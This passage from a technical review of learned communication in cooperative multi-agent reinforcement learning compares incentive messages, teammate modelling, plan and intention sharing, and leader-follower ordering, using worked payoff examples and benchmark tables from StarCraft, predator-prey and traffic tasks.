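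The agents had little incentive to use a separate message for every row. With the original payoffs, doing so earns 7.67 on average, while sharing a message between B and C earns 7.33. A receiver that plays B also risks −30 if the row is A. The simulating sender separated the rows anyway, and the pair reached the best policy in about 300 rounds. In further tests on 2,000 games with random payoffs, half with three states and half with 32, the simulating sender led to the best policy in nearly every run.

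One of the competing senders learned a model of the receiver's actual choices and sent whichever message led to the highest reward, but it got stuck more often. While the receiver's policy is still poor, the sender's best response to it can be a poor messaging policy, which gives the receiver no reason to improve. Claus and Boutilier's agents got stuck in a similar way when each correctly predicted that the other would play B.

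The simulating sender avoids the trap because it models an ideal listener. In these experiments, the real receiver learned from rewards which action to take after each message, without Bayesian inference, and clear messages made this easier to learn.

However, a clear message is not always the most useful one. If there are fewer messages than states, some states have to share a message, and the simulation does not account for confusing which states would reduce the reward most.

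The advantage was also smaller in a harder task, Treasure Hunt. One agent can easily see which tunnel holds the treasure but cannot reach it, while the other can reach it but would have to search the tunnels to find it. Exact inference is impossible in this task, so the sender divides each message's current probability by a running average of how often it uses that message. This raised the average reward over 12 runs from 11.6 to 14.3, and 11 of the runs exceeded 13, the most that agents can earn without communicating. Another method, which trains the sender with a bonus for informative messages, reached 16.5 in Bhatt and Buro's implementation, though the method's inventors had reported 14.2.

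### Adding advice to a teammate's action values

In a signalling game, the receiver has to learn what each message means. MAIC, the method of Yuan and colleagues, removes this step by using *incentive messages*, which are vectors with one number per action that the receiver adds to its own action values. Yuan and colleagues argue that when messages are extra inputs to a policy, the receiver has to learn how to act in many more situations. An incentive message leaves the inputs to the receiver's network unchanged.

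Agent $i$ writes a message to teammate $j$ in four steps, and the receiver carries out the fifth:

1. The encoder reads agent $i$'s local history $h_i$ and teammate $j$'s identity, and produces the latent vector $z_{ij}$, which training shapes partly through the mutual-information loss.
2. A second network computes a message vector $v_{ij} = f(h_i, z_{ij})$ with one entry for each action. A positive entry favours an action and a negative entry discourages it.
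3. Agent $i$ computes an attention weight for each teammate:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, q_i \cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp(\lambda\, q_i \cdot k_{il})}.$$

Here $q_i$ is a vector computed from the agent's own history, $k_{ij}$ is a vector computed from $z_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on a few teammates. Each sender's weights over its teammates add up to 1.

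4. The agent multiplies the vector by the weight to get the message, $m_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} v_{ij}$.
5. Teammate $j$ adds all the messages it receives to its own values and takes the action with the highest total:

$$Q_j(h_j, a) = Q_j^{\mathrm{loc}}(h_j, a) + \sum_{i \neq j} m_{ij}(a).$$

Suppose a unit in a battle values attacking at 2.0, retreating at 2.3 and holding its position at 1.0. A teammate's message vector is (1.0, −0.2, 0).

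| | Attack | Retreat | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own values | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.00 | Retreat |
| With the message at weight 0.69 | 2.69 | 2.16 | 1.00 | Attack |
| With the message at weight 0.11 | 2.11 | 2.28 | 1.00 | Retreat |

The choice changes once the weight exceeds 0.25. Both weights in the table come from one moment in a foraging game that Yuan and colleagues examined. At that moment, agent 4 gave 0.69 of its weight to agent 2, 0.20 to agent 3 and 0.11 to agent 1.

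The weights limit how much attention each sender can give, but not the total influence on each receiver. At the same moment in the foraging game, the weights directed at agent 4 added up to 2.02 and those directed at agent 1 to 0.11. In the battle example, two teammates that each sent the same vector at a weight of 0.2 would together change the receiver's choice, although neither could alone.

During training, the mixing network combines the values that already include the messages. The error in the joint action value also trains the sender, so no one has to define good advice.

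### How MAIC performed

Yuan and colleagues tested MAIC with five random seeds per task. They compared it with QMIX and two methods that use messages, NDQ and TMC. TMC also adds messages to action values, but each agent broadcasts the same message to all its teammates.

In the foraging task, four agents had 50 steps to collect two items of food on a 10 × 10 grid. MAIC came close to the maximum return after 0.8 million training steps, sooner than any other method. In Hallway, three agents start at random positions in corridors of 2, 6 and 10 squares, and each sees only its own position. They earn a reward only if all three reach the goal at the same step, and the episode ends as soon as any of them arrives. An agent one step from the goal should therefore wait for its teammates, but it needs messages to know where they are because it can't work this out from its own history. MAIC learned to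 solve this task, while QMIX and TMC almost always failed and NDQ succeeded with only a few seeds.

The largest test covered 13 SMAC maps, seven of them in the hardest category, and added QPLEX to the comparison. After 2 million steps, MAIC's average win rate was nearly 20 percentage points above those of the other methods. MAIC was the best method on 10 maps, but a lead of 0.1 percentage points was enough to count, so the average is better evidence of the size of the gain. On two maps, Yuan and colleagues also combined MAIC with each of VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, and each combination beat that method alone.

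#### A smaller gain in later tests

*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran the original MAIC code on three SMACv2 tasks. The table gives win rates in per cent after 3 million steps, averaged over five seeds. The last column is for QMIX agents that could see the full state while acting.

| Task | QMIX | MAIC | QMIX with the full state |
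|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 64.8 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 34.8 | 38.6 | 40.1 |

MAIC gained only 2 to 4 points over QMIX, about as much as the results varied between seeds. One reason may be that agents have little to gain from sharing information in these tasks, since even access to the full state added only 3 to 8 points. The two sets of experiments also used different versions of StarCraft II. LAMDA-RL, which maintains the public code, warns that results from different versions are not always comparable, so the useful comparison is between methods within each study.

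The same tests give some support to Yuan and colleagues' argument for leaving the receiver's inputs unchanged. QMIX agents that received all their teammates' raw observations as extra inputs won only 7 to 18 per cent of battles. The amount of input cannot fully explain this, because adding the full state, also a large input, helped. But MAIC's messages at least did no harm on average, perhaps because a sender with nothing useful to add can learn to send numbers close to zero.

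MAIC also takes longer to train than QMIX. On two other StarCraft maps, Bae and colleagues measured training times of 7 hours 45 minutes for MAIC and 4 hours 12 minutes for QMIX on one, and 8 hours 32 minutes and 5 hours 42 minutes on the other.

### What disappears with the teammate model

Yuan and colleagues ran three ablations on two SMAC maps, MMM2 and 2c_vs_64zg. A QMIX agent with about as many parameters as MAIC did no better than ordinary QMIX, and did worse on MMM2, so MAIC's advantage does not come from network size. A version of MAIC that gave every teammate equal weight but still sent each one a separate message came second to full MAIC. A version without the teammate model performed about as well as QMIX.

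Without the teammate model, MAIC's sender cannot distinguish one receiver from another, because the teammate's identity enters the message network only through the latent vector. The sender therefore broadcasts the same vector to everybody. In a battle where one unit should attack while another retreats, a broadcast that favours attacking helps the first unit and misleads the second. Removing the model thus removes targeted messages as well as predictions, so the last result does not show that predicting teammates accounts for almost all of MAIC's advantage.

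The ablation therefore removes the latent vector, the loss that trains it, and the ability to address teammates individually, all together. It shows that individual messages matter on these maps, but a sender may be able to write them without predicting anything. The sender could learn, for instance, that a certain unit is fragile and should usually retreat when enemies are near.

A fairer control would give the message network the teammate's identity directly:

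$$v_{ij} = f(h_i, d_j).$$

This version could still send each teammate a different message and keep the attention weights, but it would have no latent vector or teammate-modelling loss. If it matched MAIC, the gain would come from addressing teammates individually. If it fell to QMIX's level, the case for the teammate model would be much stronger. A match with MAIC is plausible because the mutual-information loss does not require the latent vector to carry information about the teammate.

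AIM matched or beat MAIC on several maps without any messages, so it is also unclear how much these StarCraft battles depend on advice.

### Sending a teammate its own inferred goal

*ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) trains its teammate model on explicit facts about teammates. Its name refers to theory of mind, the human ability to work out what other people see, believe and want. In the main test, a surveillance task, four fixed sensors rotate to keep as many of five moving targets in view as possible. Sensors have a limited range, and obstacles can hide targets. The reward is the share of targets that at least one sensor covers.

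Each sensor chooses which targets to follow, and a simple hand-written rule then turns it towards them. Before choosing, the sensor models each teammate in two stages.

The sensor first estimates which targets a teammate can see. It knows where its teammates stand and which way they face, and a recurrent network combines this with the sensor's own view over time. The sensor then estimates the probability that the teammate will choose each target as a goal. Both stages learn by cross-entropy from the targets the teammate saw and the goals it chose, which are recorded during centralised training. In tests, the first stage was right 98 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guesses.

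The message to a teammate is the sender's estimate of that teammate's goals. With five targets, it contains five probabilities. The receiver adds up the messages from all senders, and the sum shows how strongly the others expect it to follow each target. The receiver then feeds this sum into its decision network, along with its own observation and its predictions of its teammates' goals.

A message telling a teammate what it is probably going to do can be useful because it also reveals which targets the sender is leaving to that teammate. In one recorded episode, sensor D had been following targets 1, 2 and 4 but could no longer keep all three in view. After a message from sensor A, D inferred that A would cover targets 1 and 2, and turned to target 4.

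The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If a receiver tends to choose the goals its teammates expect, the team can agree on a division of labour without a central coordinator. Some of the 80 per cent accuracy may come from this effect, because the sensors choose their goals after reading the messages. The figure doesn't measure how well a sender could predict a teammate that had received no message.

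#### Coverage with four sensors and five targets

The table compares ToM2C with its ablations and with other methods. All of them used the same rule for turning the sensors.

| Method | How the sensors share information | Targets covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ToM2C | Inferred goals, sent to selected teammates | 75.4 |
| ToM2C without messages | Not at all | 71.6 |
| TarMAC | Messages broadcast to everyone | 70.6 |
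| ToM2C without the teammate model | Messages only | 67.7 |
| MAPPO | Not at all | 66.9 |
| I2C | Observations sent to selected teammates | 66.3 |
| HiT-MAC | Through a central coordinator | 61.5 |
| A2C, a basic actor-critic method | Not at all | 38.4 |

A search program with a full view of the environment, which chose the best joint rotation one step ahead, covered about 80 per cent. ToM2C came fairly close to this strong reference policy using only local views and short messages.

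Removing the teammate model reduced coverage by 7.7 points, about twice as much as removing messages. Without messages, ToM2C still covered slightly more targets than TarMAC with a broadcast channel. In this task, much of the benefit seems to come from each sensor using its predictions to choose its own goals.

The size of the difference is hard to interpret, for much the same reason as in MAIC. ToM2C uses its teammate model's outputs to decide whom to message. When Wang and colleagues removed the model, they had to replace those outputs with encoded observations, which they acknowledge breaks the local communication mechanism. Some of the 7.7-point difference therefore comes from the damage to communication.

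Removing both parts reduces ToM2C to A2C, which reached 38.4 per cent coverage. Adding back either part alone recovers most of the lost coverage, which suggests that the two partly do the same job. But MAPPO reached 66.9 per cent with neither part, so a better underlying learning algorithm can also make up much of the difference. The variation reported by Wang and colleagues is across 1,000 test episodes and does not measure how much the results would change if they retrained the sensors.

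In a second task, seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks. ToM2C scored −0.79, where a score closer to zero is better. HiT-MAC, which uses a central coordinator that collects every agent's observation, did slightly better at −0.61. The other methods scored between −1.59 and −2.75. They had to learn how to move as well as where to go, while ToM2C and HiT-MAC used a hand-written rule for movement, so the gap between the two groups is weak evidence for teammate modelling.

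### When the receiver knew better

A persuasive message can make the team worse off when the sender's model of its teammate is wrong. In the battle example, suppose the sender has seen that the enemy is weak, but only the receiver has seen reinforcements arriving. The receiver therefore correctly values attacking at 1.8 and retreating at 2.3. The sender's message, at weight 0.69, raises the receiver's value for attacking to 2.49 and lowers its value for retreating to 2.16. The receiver then attacks, which is actually worth 0.5 less than retreating.

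At that weight, the message favours attacking over retreating by 0.83, so it overrides any smaller preference for retreating. If the reinforcements had lowered the receiver's value for attacking to 1.4, the receiver would not have followed the message. A receiver with strong evidence of its own therefore has some protection against mistaken additive messages. But nothing limits the size of the message vector, and several senders can make the same mistake at once.

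Training the sender on the team's reward does not necessarily remove such messages. Suppose that when there are no reinforcements, attacking is the right choice, and the same message persuades the receiver to attack and gains the team 0.7. If the sender cannot tell whether there are reinforcements, sending the message raises the team's average reward as long as more than 42 per cent of battles have none. The sender could therefore learn to give advice that is wrong more than half the time.

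The receiver can learn to compensate, because training fits the sum of its own values and the messages. In battles with visible reinforcements, its value for attacking can fall until the usual message no longer changes its choice. The receiver needs enough training on such battles and a sender whose messages stay much the same, so the risk is greatest in rare situations and with unfamiliar teammates. Because the receiver's own values have adjusted to the messages, they may be unreliable without them.

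#### Advice from an uncertain sender

A sender's attention weights in MAIC must add up to 1 even if it knows little about any teammate, so the weights don't measure how much it knows. In the foraging game, agent 1 was far from the others, and Yuan and colleagues describe its weights as slightly arbitrary. It gave agent 2 a weight of 0.94, while agent 4, which had a better view of agent 2, gave it only 0.69. Agent 1 could limit its influence by sending a vector of small numbers, but it has to learn to do so.

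ToM2C gives the receiver more control because it feeds messages into the receiver's decision network rather than adding them to the receiver's values. The network can learn to give the messages less weight when the receiver's own view is clear. But the receiver gets only the sum of the messages, so it can't discount one sender whose view is poor. Wu and colleagues warn that wrong models of teammates can distort an agent's decisions even without communication, so AIM tries to filter those models by accuracy.

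Agents can also fail to coordinate when they give each other good advice at the same time. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, suppose one agent is about to choose left and the other right. Each predicts the mismatch and persuades the other to switch, so they choose right and left and still fail to match. To avoid this, they need a convention about which agent switches, or a message about what the sender itself intends to do.

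#### Advice that arrives late

A message can be right when the sender writes it and wrong when the receiver uses it. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, propose judging a late message by two comparisons. Its gain is the difference between the estimated future reward with the message and with no message at all. Its delay cost is the KL divergence between the receiver's action probabilities given up-to-date information from the sender and those given the late message. The overall score is

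$$c = \text{gain} - \lambda \times \text{delay cost},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agents are about late messages.

Suppose a message to attack arrives two steps late, after the enemy has regrouped. If the receiver would have retreated without it, and retreating is now better, the gain is negative. Gao and colleagues compute the gain and the delay cost during centralised training, when the algorithm has access to the up-to-date information. The gain could also identify advice that was wrong from the start, because it compares the receiver's prospects with and without the message. The delay cost could not identify such advice, since an up-to-date message from a sender with a wrong model may be just as misleading.

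#### Sending facts instead

A sender can avoid some of these risks by passing on what it has seen and leaving the decision to the receiver. Bae and colleagues take this approach in LMAC. Before training, a large language model writes a fixed program that selects which observations to send to which agents, to help every agent reconstruct the full state. On one StarCraft map, ten units must converge on an enemy that only an eleventh can locate. The program has that unit send the enemy's position relative to itself, along with information that helps the others work out where it is.

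LMAC won 67.9, 58.0 and 42.2 per cent of battles in the three SMACv2 tasks, 4 to 6 percentage points more than MAIC. The two methods also differ in their networks and training losses, so the result does not isolate the effect of sending facts instead of advice. The receiver can combine facts with what it alone has seen, such as the arriving reinforcements. But it has to learn how to use them, which incentive messages were meant to avoid.

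## Sending the sender's own plan

In a *plan message*, the sender tells the receiver what it intends to do and lets the receiver choose how to respond. In the load example, the first agent can announce that it is about to lift. If the teammate always lifts in reply, the team earns 1 every time. If the teammate announces its plan instead, the first agent learns on which three occasions in ten it should lift, and the team earns only 0.3 on average.

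Once a sender has chosen its next action, it can simply announce it. Announcing several steps ahead is harder because the sender's later actions depend on what its teammates do in the meantime, so it needs a teammate model to forecast its own behaviour.

### Intention Sharing, step by step

Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare a plan message to a car's turn signal, which shows other drivers where the car is going rather than what its driver can see. In their method, Intention Sharing (IS), agent $i$ writes its message in five steps:

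1. **Predict the teammates' actions.** A teammate model takes the agent's observation $o_t$ and outputs a guess $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{-i,t}$ at what every teammate is doing now.
2. **Predict the next observation.** A second network estimates how the observation will change:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = o_t + f(o_t, a_t, \hat{\mathbf{a}}_{-i,t}).$$

3. **Roll the prediction forward.** The agent feeds $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ into its own policy to get its next action, then repeats the first two steps from there. The result is an imagined trajectory of $H$ steps, of which only the first is real.
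4. **Weight the steps.** An attention layer compares each imagined step with the messages the agent has just received, and produces weights $\alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_{H-1}$ that add up to 1.
5. **Send the summary.** The message is the weighted sum

$$m_{i,t} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \alpha_k\, W \tau_{t+k},$$

where $\tau_{t+k}$ is the observation and action $k$ steps ahead and $W$ is a learned matrix. Every teammate receives the message at the next time step.

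The two prediction networks learn from recorded play by minimising squared error. The attention layer learns from the gradients of all the agents' policies, so it learns to emphasise whichever part of the plan helps the team. During a rollout, the agent keeps the received messages fixed, although its teammates would send new ones. Kim and colleagues found that predicting those future messages caused larger errors.

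#### Tasks and results

Kim and colleagues built IS on MADDPG and tested it in three environments with ten random seeds each. In predator-prey, teams of two, three or four agents caught nine stationary prey, and the four-agent version required two predators for each catch. In cooperative navigation, three agents each had to reach their own landmark without colliding. In the traffic junction, three or four cars chose how far to move at each step. Each car could see the others' positions but not their routes.

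Kim and colleagues report learning curves instead of final scores, and the curves show IS outperforming plain MADDPG and four methods with other kinds of message. The clearest case is predator-prey with four agents, where the other messages brought no benefit over MADDPG. These agents already saw the positions of all predators and prey, so messages about the present could add little. Messages containing the sender's current observation and action did no better than MADDPG in any of the environments, probably because they arrived one step late.

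The gain could also have come from the rollout itself, since an agent that imagines its future may act better even if it doesn't share what it imagined. To check this, Kim and colleagues gave MADDPG agents their own imagined trajectories as an extra input but no messages. IS did better in both versions of predator-prey tested, one with two agents and one with three.

They also varied the rollout length on two tasks. Rollouts of 3, 5 and 7 steps all outperformed the MADDPG baseline by the end of training, but training was slower with 7. With 5 steps, the average attention weights in three-agent predator-prey were as follows.

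| | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents see everything** | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| **Agents see only nearby teammates** | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents with a full view send more about the distant future, while agents with a partial view send more about the near future. The differences are small, and in both cases about two-thirds of the weight falls on imagined steps. How the weights change from moment to moment probably matters more. Replacing them with a constant 0.2 for every step reduced performance in four-agent predator-prey to the level of MADDPG, even though most of the average weights were not far from 0.2. In one episode, agents near a prey put the most weight on the step at which they would reach it.

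The same episode shows plans changing in response to messages. At first, agents 1 and 3 both planned to go left. After the first exchange, agent 3 turned towards prey near the centre instead. This made its first message false, but did no harm because agent 1 did not also change course.

### When both agents revise their plans

*Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2021) calls a mismatch between the plan an agent sends and the action it takes "message deceiving", although no agent intends to deceive. In its example, two agents meet at a crossroads and each announces that it will wait. Each then decides to move because the other is waiting, so both messages turn out to be false and the agents collide.

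Suppose the team earns 1 if exactly one car goes, 0 if both wait and −2 if both go. Each car makes a provisional plan and sends it to the other. In the middle columns, both cars then choose the best reply to the plan they received. In the last two columns, only the second car revises its plan.

| Plans | Actions if both revise | Reward | Actions if only the second revises | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
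| Both wait | Both go | −2 | First waits, second goes | 1 |
| Both go | Both wait | 0 | First goes, second waits | 1 |
| First goes, second waits | No change | 1 | No change | 1 |
| First waits, second goes | No change | 1 | No change | 1 |

If the four pairs of plans are equally likely, the cars average 0 when both revise. They would also average 0 if they sent no messages and carried out their original plans, so the exchange only swaps stalls and collisions. When only the second car revises, the team always earns 1. This requires the first car to carry out the plan it sent and the second to wait for that message before choosing.

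Trained agents can avoid the trap in a two-way exchange if one learns to ignore the other's message, as agent 1 in effect did in the predator-prey episode. Liu and colleagues argue that attention layers are unlikely to learn this because they spread relative weights over all the senders instead of excluding any. Identical agents with identical views have a further difficulty, since neither has more reason than the other to keep its plan.

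#### The leader-follower forest

Liu and colleagues enforce one-way sharing by arranging the team into trees. A network estimates how much each agent's choice depends on each of the others. The agent the others depend on most becomes the first leader, and agents join below the one they depend on most. If the next candidate depends more on an agent outside the tree, the algorithm starts another tree. Leaders choose first and pass their actions down, and each follower chooses after receiving the actions of all the agents above it. The trees can change at every step. Reinforcement learning trains the network that builds the trees, rewarding it for higher team value and for making agents more certain of their choices.

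In small matrix games, agents reliably found the best joint action with one-way sharing, but fluctuated and missed it with no sharing or two-way sharing. The larger test had eight predators and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Two predators had to attempt a catch together to earn 10, and a lone attempt brought the team a penalty. The leader-follower forest learned the task at every penalty tested. IS failed, and so did CommNet, the method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, once the penalty reached 1.25. On four SMAC maps, agents using the forest won significantly more often than those using IS and the other message-based methods.

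One-way sharing also increases the range of rewards the agents' summed values can represent, so these results do not measure the harm from false plans alone. The forest uses VDN's sum of values, which normally cannot represent cases where one agent's best action depends on another's. Once the follower's network receives the leader's action, the sum becomes $Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_1, a_2)$, which can represent any reward table for two agents, including the one for the load.

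A comparison at a penalty of 2.25 comes closer to isolating the effect. Agents that exchanged plans in both directions through attention failed, as did plain VDN. Agents that chose one after another in a fixed line learned the task, at first faster than the forest, though the forest ended with a higher reward. Most of the benefit there seems to come from having some order. But a line is slow, because the last of eight agents has to wait for the other seven. Liu and colleagues limit the depth of the trees to save time, but if the limit is too low, the agents have almost no plans to share.

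### Choosing who goes first, or letting nobody lead

The order can also determine which joint action the team learns. In the climbing game, a leader that learns while its follower still plays at random starts with C, because C has the highest average payoff whether the leader picks the row or the column. The best reply to C earns 5 if the leader picks the row and 6 if it picks the column. Either leader can reach the payoff of 11 only if it keeps trying A until the follower has learned to answer with A.

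*Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in its own matrix game. Agents reached the best outcome when the first agent led, but often got stuck with a worse one when the second led or when they chose simultaneously. In the paper's method, SeqComm, each agent predicts several futures in which it moves first and the others follow in random orders. The agent with the highest average predicted reward becomes the leader, and the team fills the remaining places in the same way. Agents then send their actual actions to those later in the order. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) still used such an order, and adjusted messages for their estimated effect on the receivers' values.

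Agents can also coordinate without a leader by exchanging plans several times before acting. Suppose each car changes its plan with probability one half whenever the two cars' plans clash. A clash ends when exactly one car changes its plan, which happens half the time. Their initial plans clash half the time, so the cars have compatible plans 96.9 per cent of the time after four exchanges and 99.8 per cent after eight.

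*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to do something like this. Each agent starts with a random provisional action and revises it over several rounds as it receives its neighbours' provisional actions. In one test, two agents had to swap ends of a narrow corridor. Three methods that chose each agent's final action separately produced a compatible pair about half the time, even though their agents also exchanged messages. Decentralized Master-Mind, trained with four rounds, produced one 94.8 per cent of the time when tested with four rounds, 99.6 per cent with eight and 99.9 per cent with twelve. Two-way sharing is therefore safe if the agents can keep exchanging plans until the plans stop changing. The false-plan problem arises when agents have to act immediately after revising their plans simultaneously.

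### Plan messages against learned messages

A designer can also leave the content of messages entirely to training. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compared messages learned this way with plan messages in a grid world where two agents had to occupy two different goals within 200 steps. Each agent knew its own position and saw other objects only within two squares.

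In the learned version, each agent sent one bit per step, and the reward alone determined what the bit meant. In the plan version, each agent imagined three steps ahead with its own policy, and an attention network compressed these steps into eight symbols, each with eight possible values. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Grid | No messages | Learned bit | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
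| 10 × 10 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 99.9 |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 96.5 |

The plan version did almost as well on the larger grid, while the learned version's success rate fell by more than half. But the plan message carries 24 bits per step, compared with one for the learned message, and the plan version's network is larger. Hill and colleagues tried to give the learned version more capacity, but training reached a 1 per cent success rate only when the message was a single symbol with two or three possible values. Learned messages were therefore fragile in this set-up. It is still unclear whether a 24-bit summary of the agent's present observation, written by the same network, would have done as well as a plan.

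The zeros in the first column are also hard to explain by the lack of messages. Without messages, each agent could still walk a fixed loop through all 100 cells of the 10 × 10 grid and stop at the first goal its teammate had not taken, so both would be in place within about 100 steps. Even two agents moving at random would succeed in roughly 3 per cent of episodes. The baseline's training must have failed for some other reason, and the same weakness may have held back the learned version. On a 6 × 6 grid with a partial view, replacing all the learned messages with a constant lowered success only from 31.9 to 30.3 per cent.

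It is also unclear how far the plan messages were plans. Kim and colleagues trained their predictors on what happened next, whereas Hill and colleagues trained the whole system on the reward, with no loss comparing imagined states with real ones. The three imagined steps could therefore have become extra layers for computing a useful message, whether or not they forecast anything. Comparing them with what the agents went on to do would show whether they were forecasts.

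### Training messages to reveal actions

A message can carry information about the sender's next action without any rollout. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train one team to perform several related tasks with a shared message format. Multi-task Communication Skills (MCS) encodes each agent's observation as a message of ten numbers. During training only, an extra network predicts the senders' actions from their messages. The encoder is trained to reduce that network's errors, so it learns to include information that helps predict those actions.

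The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the true actions, so lowering it raises the standard lower bound on the mutual information between messages and actions. Unlike the loss in MAIC, it can't be minimized with uninformative messages, because the predictor's only input is the messages. But it doesn't require each message to reveal its own sender's action. The predictor receives all the messages together, and the agents choose their actions after receiving them, so the actions may depend on the whole exchange.

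The table gives average success rates in per cent for MCS and two multi-task methods that don't use messages. In the AliceBob tasks, one agent must stand on a button while another collects the matching item.

| Tasks | MCS | DT2GS | RIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceBob, two agents | 98 | 4 | 100 |
| AliceBob, three agents | 99 | 52 | 83 |
| SMAC, marines | 69 | 69 | 22 |
| SMAC, stalkers and zealots | 92 | 55 | 43 |

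MCS also led in two football tasks, with 79 per cent against 66 for DT2GS. But RIT did slightly better than MCS with two agents, and DT2GS won more often on the two largest marine maps while training in 7 hours, compared with 23 for MCS.

Zhu and colleagues also report an average win rate of 6 per cent for MAIC on the marine maps, including 0 on 8m_vs_9m. Plain QMIX won 87 per cent on that map in Wu and colleagues' tests, so MAIC's low scores probably reflect the training set-up rather than the value of incentive messages. The ablation is more informative. Removing the action predictor slowed learning or lowered the win rate, and removing both the predictor and the filter that discards unimportant messages made the results much worse. The best weight for the prediction loss varied by task.

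#### Inferring intentions from received messages

*M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the extra training to the receiver. Each agent sends only the parts of its observation that a learned filter rates as important, about 60 per cent of the observation. The receiver combines the messages into a vector $z_t$. During training, one network learns to reconstruct the full state from $z_t$, and another learns to infer the team's joint action from $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$.

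The second task, which Sun and colleagues say teaches agents to infer their teammates' intentions, does so only indirectly. The later vector often shows where the teammates have moved, so the network can identify an action from its result even if $z_t$ contains no sign that it was coming. The loss rewards keeping track of the things that agents' actions change, such as positions, and leaving out the rest. To learn to anticipate actions, the network would have to predict them from $z_t$ alone.

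M2I2 had the best results in all the environments tested, with five seeds. Sun and colleagues summarise them by dividing each method's gain over a version without messages by the share of information it sends. Undoing that division gives the plain gains:

| Gain in win rate, percentage points | M2I2 | MASIA | MAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, four agents | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| SMAC | 59 | 47 | 27 |
| SMAC battles that depend on messages | 36 | 29 | 10 |

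MASIA also trains receivers to reconstruct what the team knows, but its agents send everything. M2I2 therefore achieves its lead of 7 to 12 points in the SMAC battles with less communication. It is less clear how much of that lead comes from inferring actions. Dropping the action-inference loss reduced performance in an ablation on the message-dependent battles, but Sun and colleagues had already replaced the learned filter with a random one, so they did not test removing the loss from the full method.

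### Vehicles that share their intentions

Plan messages suit traffic because drivers need to know other cars' destinations but cannot see them. In *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026), simulated cars communicate twice at every step. They first exchange their action probabilities from the previous step and summaries of what their sensors detect. Each car then predicts its observations over the next two steps, computes the probabilities it would give to actions such as accelerating, braking and changing lanes, and sends those probabilities.

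Sending probabilities lets a car show that its next action is uncertain. A car that may still brake can send 0.6 for braking and 0.4 for keeping its speed. If it sent only "braking", the message would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

Parada and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with three or four communicating cars. Some scenarios also included simulated human drivers. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which every communicating car arrived.

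| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 | 70.7 | 10.5 |
| CommNet | 64.1 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
| IntNet | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

The three methods in the middle share information about what the cars observe. IntNet's lead over the best of them, MAGIC, was largest in lane merging, at 27 points, and smallest at the intersection, at 14. With ten cars at the intersection, IntNet had collisions in 5.2 per cent of episodes and IC3Net in 15.4 per cent. With four cars there, IntNet had collisions in only 1.1 per cent, so most of its failures were probably cars that did not arrive in time. This would happen if cars sometimes all gave way to one another, though Parada and colleagues do not analyse the failures.

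The sender predicts two steps ahead because, in lane-merging tests of one to six steps, success fell and became more variable beyond two. Longer forecasts accumulate errors and commit the sender to choices it may revise.

These are large gains, but Parada and colleagues did not test IntNet with only the intentions removed, so part of its lead over MAGIC could come from the cars' previous action probabilities or the network that processes the messages. They also used three training runs per method and assumed that messages always arrive on time. They leave delays and lost messages for future work, but on real roads these would matter most when cars are close together.

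### When telling beats predicting

Telling has to repay its cost. Return to the load example, and let the teammate announce whether it will lift. If the announcement is right with probability $q$, whichever action the teammate takes, the first agent earns

$$0.3q - 0.35(1 - q) = 0.65q - 0.35$$

by following it. The same formula gives the value of a teammate model with accuracy $q$. If each message costs 0.1, a teammate that always keeps its word brings the team $0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$. A free prediction would have to be right 85 per cent of the time to match that. If the teammate keeps only nine plans in ten, the message is worth 0.135 after its cost, and a model that is right 75 per cent of the time does as well.

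Sending a plan also takes time. In IS and in the grid-world experiments of Hill and colleagues, plans reach the receiver one step after the sender writes them, so a one-step plan would arrive just as the sender carried it out. Having agents send their plans in a fixed order avoids outdated plans but makes later agents wait.

Sending a plan helps most when the sender's goal is private. A car's position does not reveal its route until it starts to turn, and no teammate model can infer a goal that has left no trace in the observing agent's local history. Even when behaviour does give clues, inferring the goal takes time and can fail, as it sometimes did in SOM, whereas the other agent could report its goal directly. A message can also name the route, which an observer often cannot predict even when it knows the destination. If every agent can already work out what the others will do, as in a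 well-rehearsed formation, plan messages add communication overhead without any benefit.

Plans must also stay stable for long enough to be useful. A leader's chosen action is stable by design. A forecast of the next two or three steps has usually been stable enough in the tasks tested so far, but a longer forecast is worth sending only when little is likely to change it. If agents revise their plans after every exchange, sending a plan is better than having teammates predict it reasonably well only if the agents choose their plans in sequence or have enough rounds of communication for the plans to stop changing.

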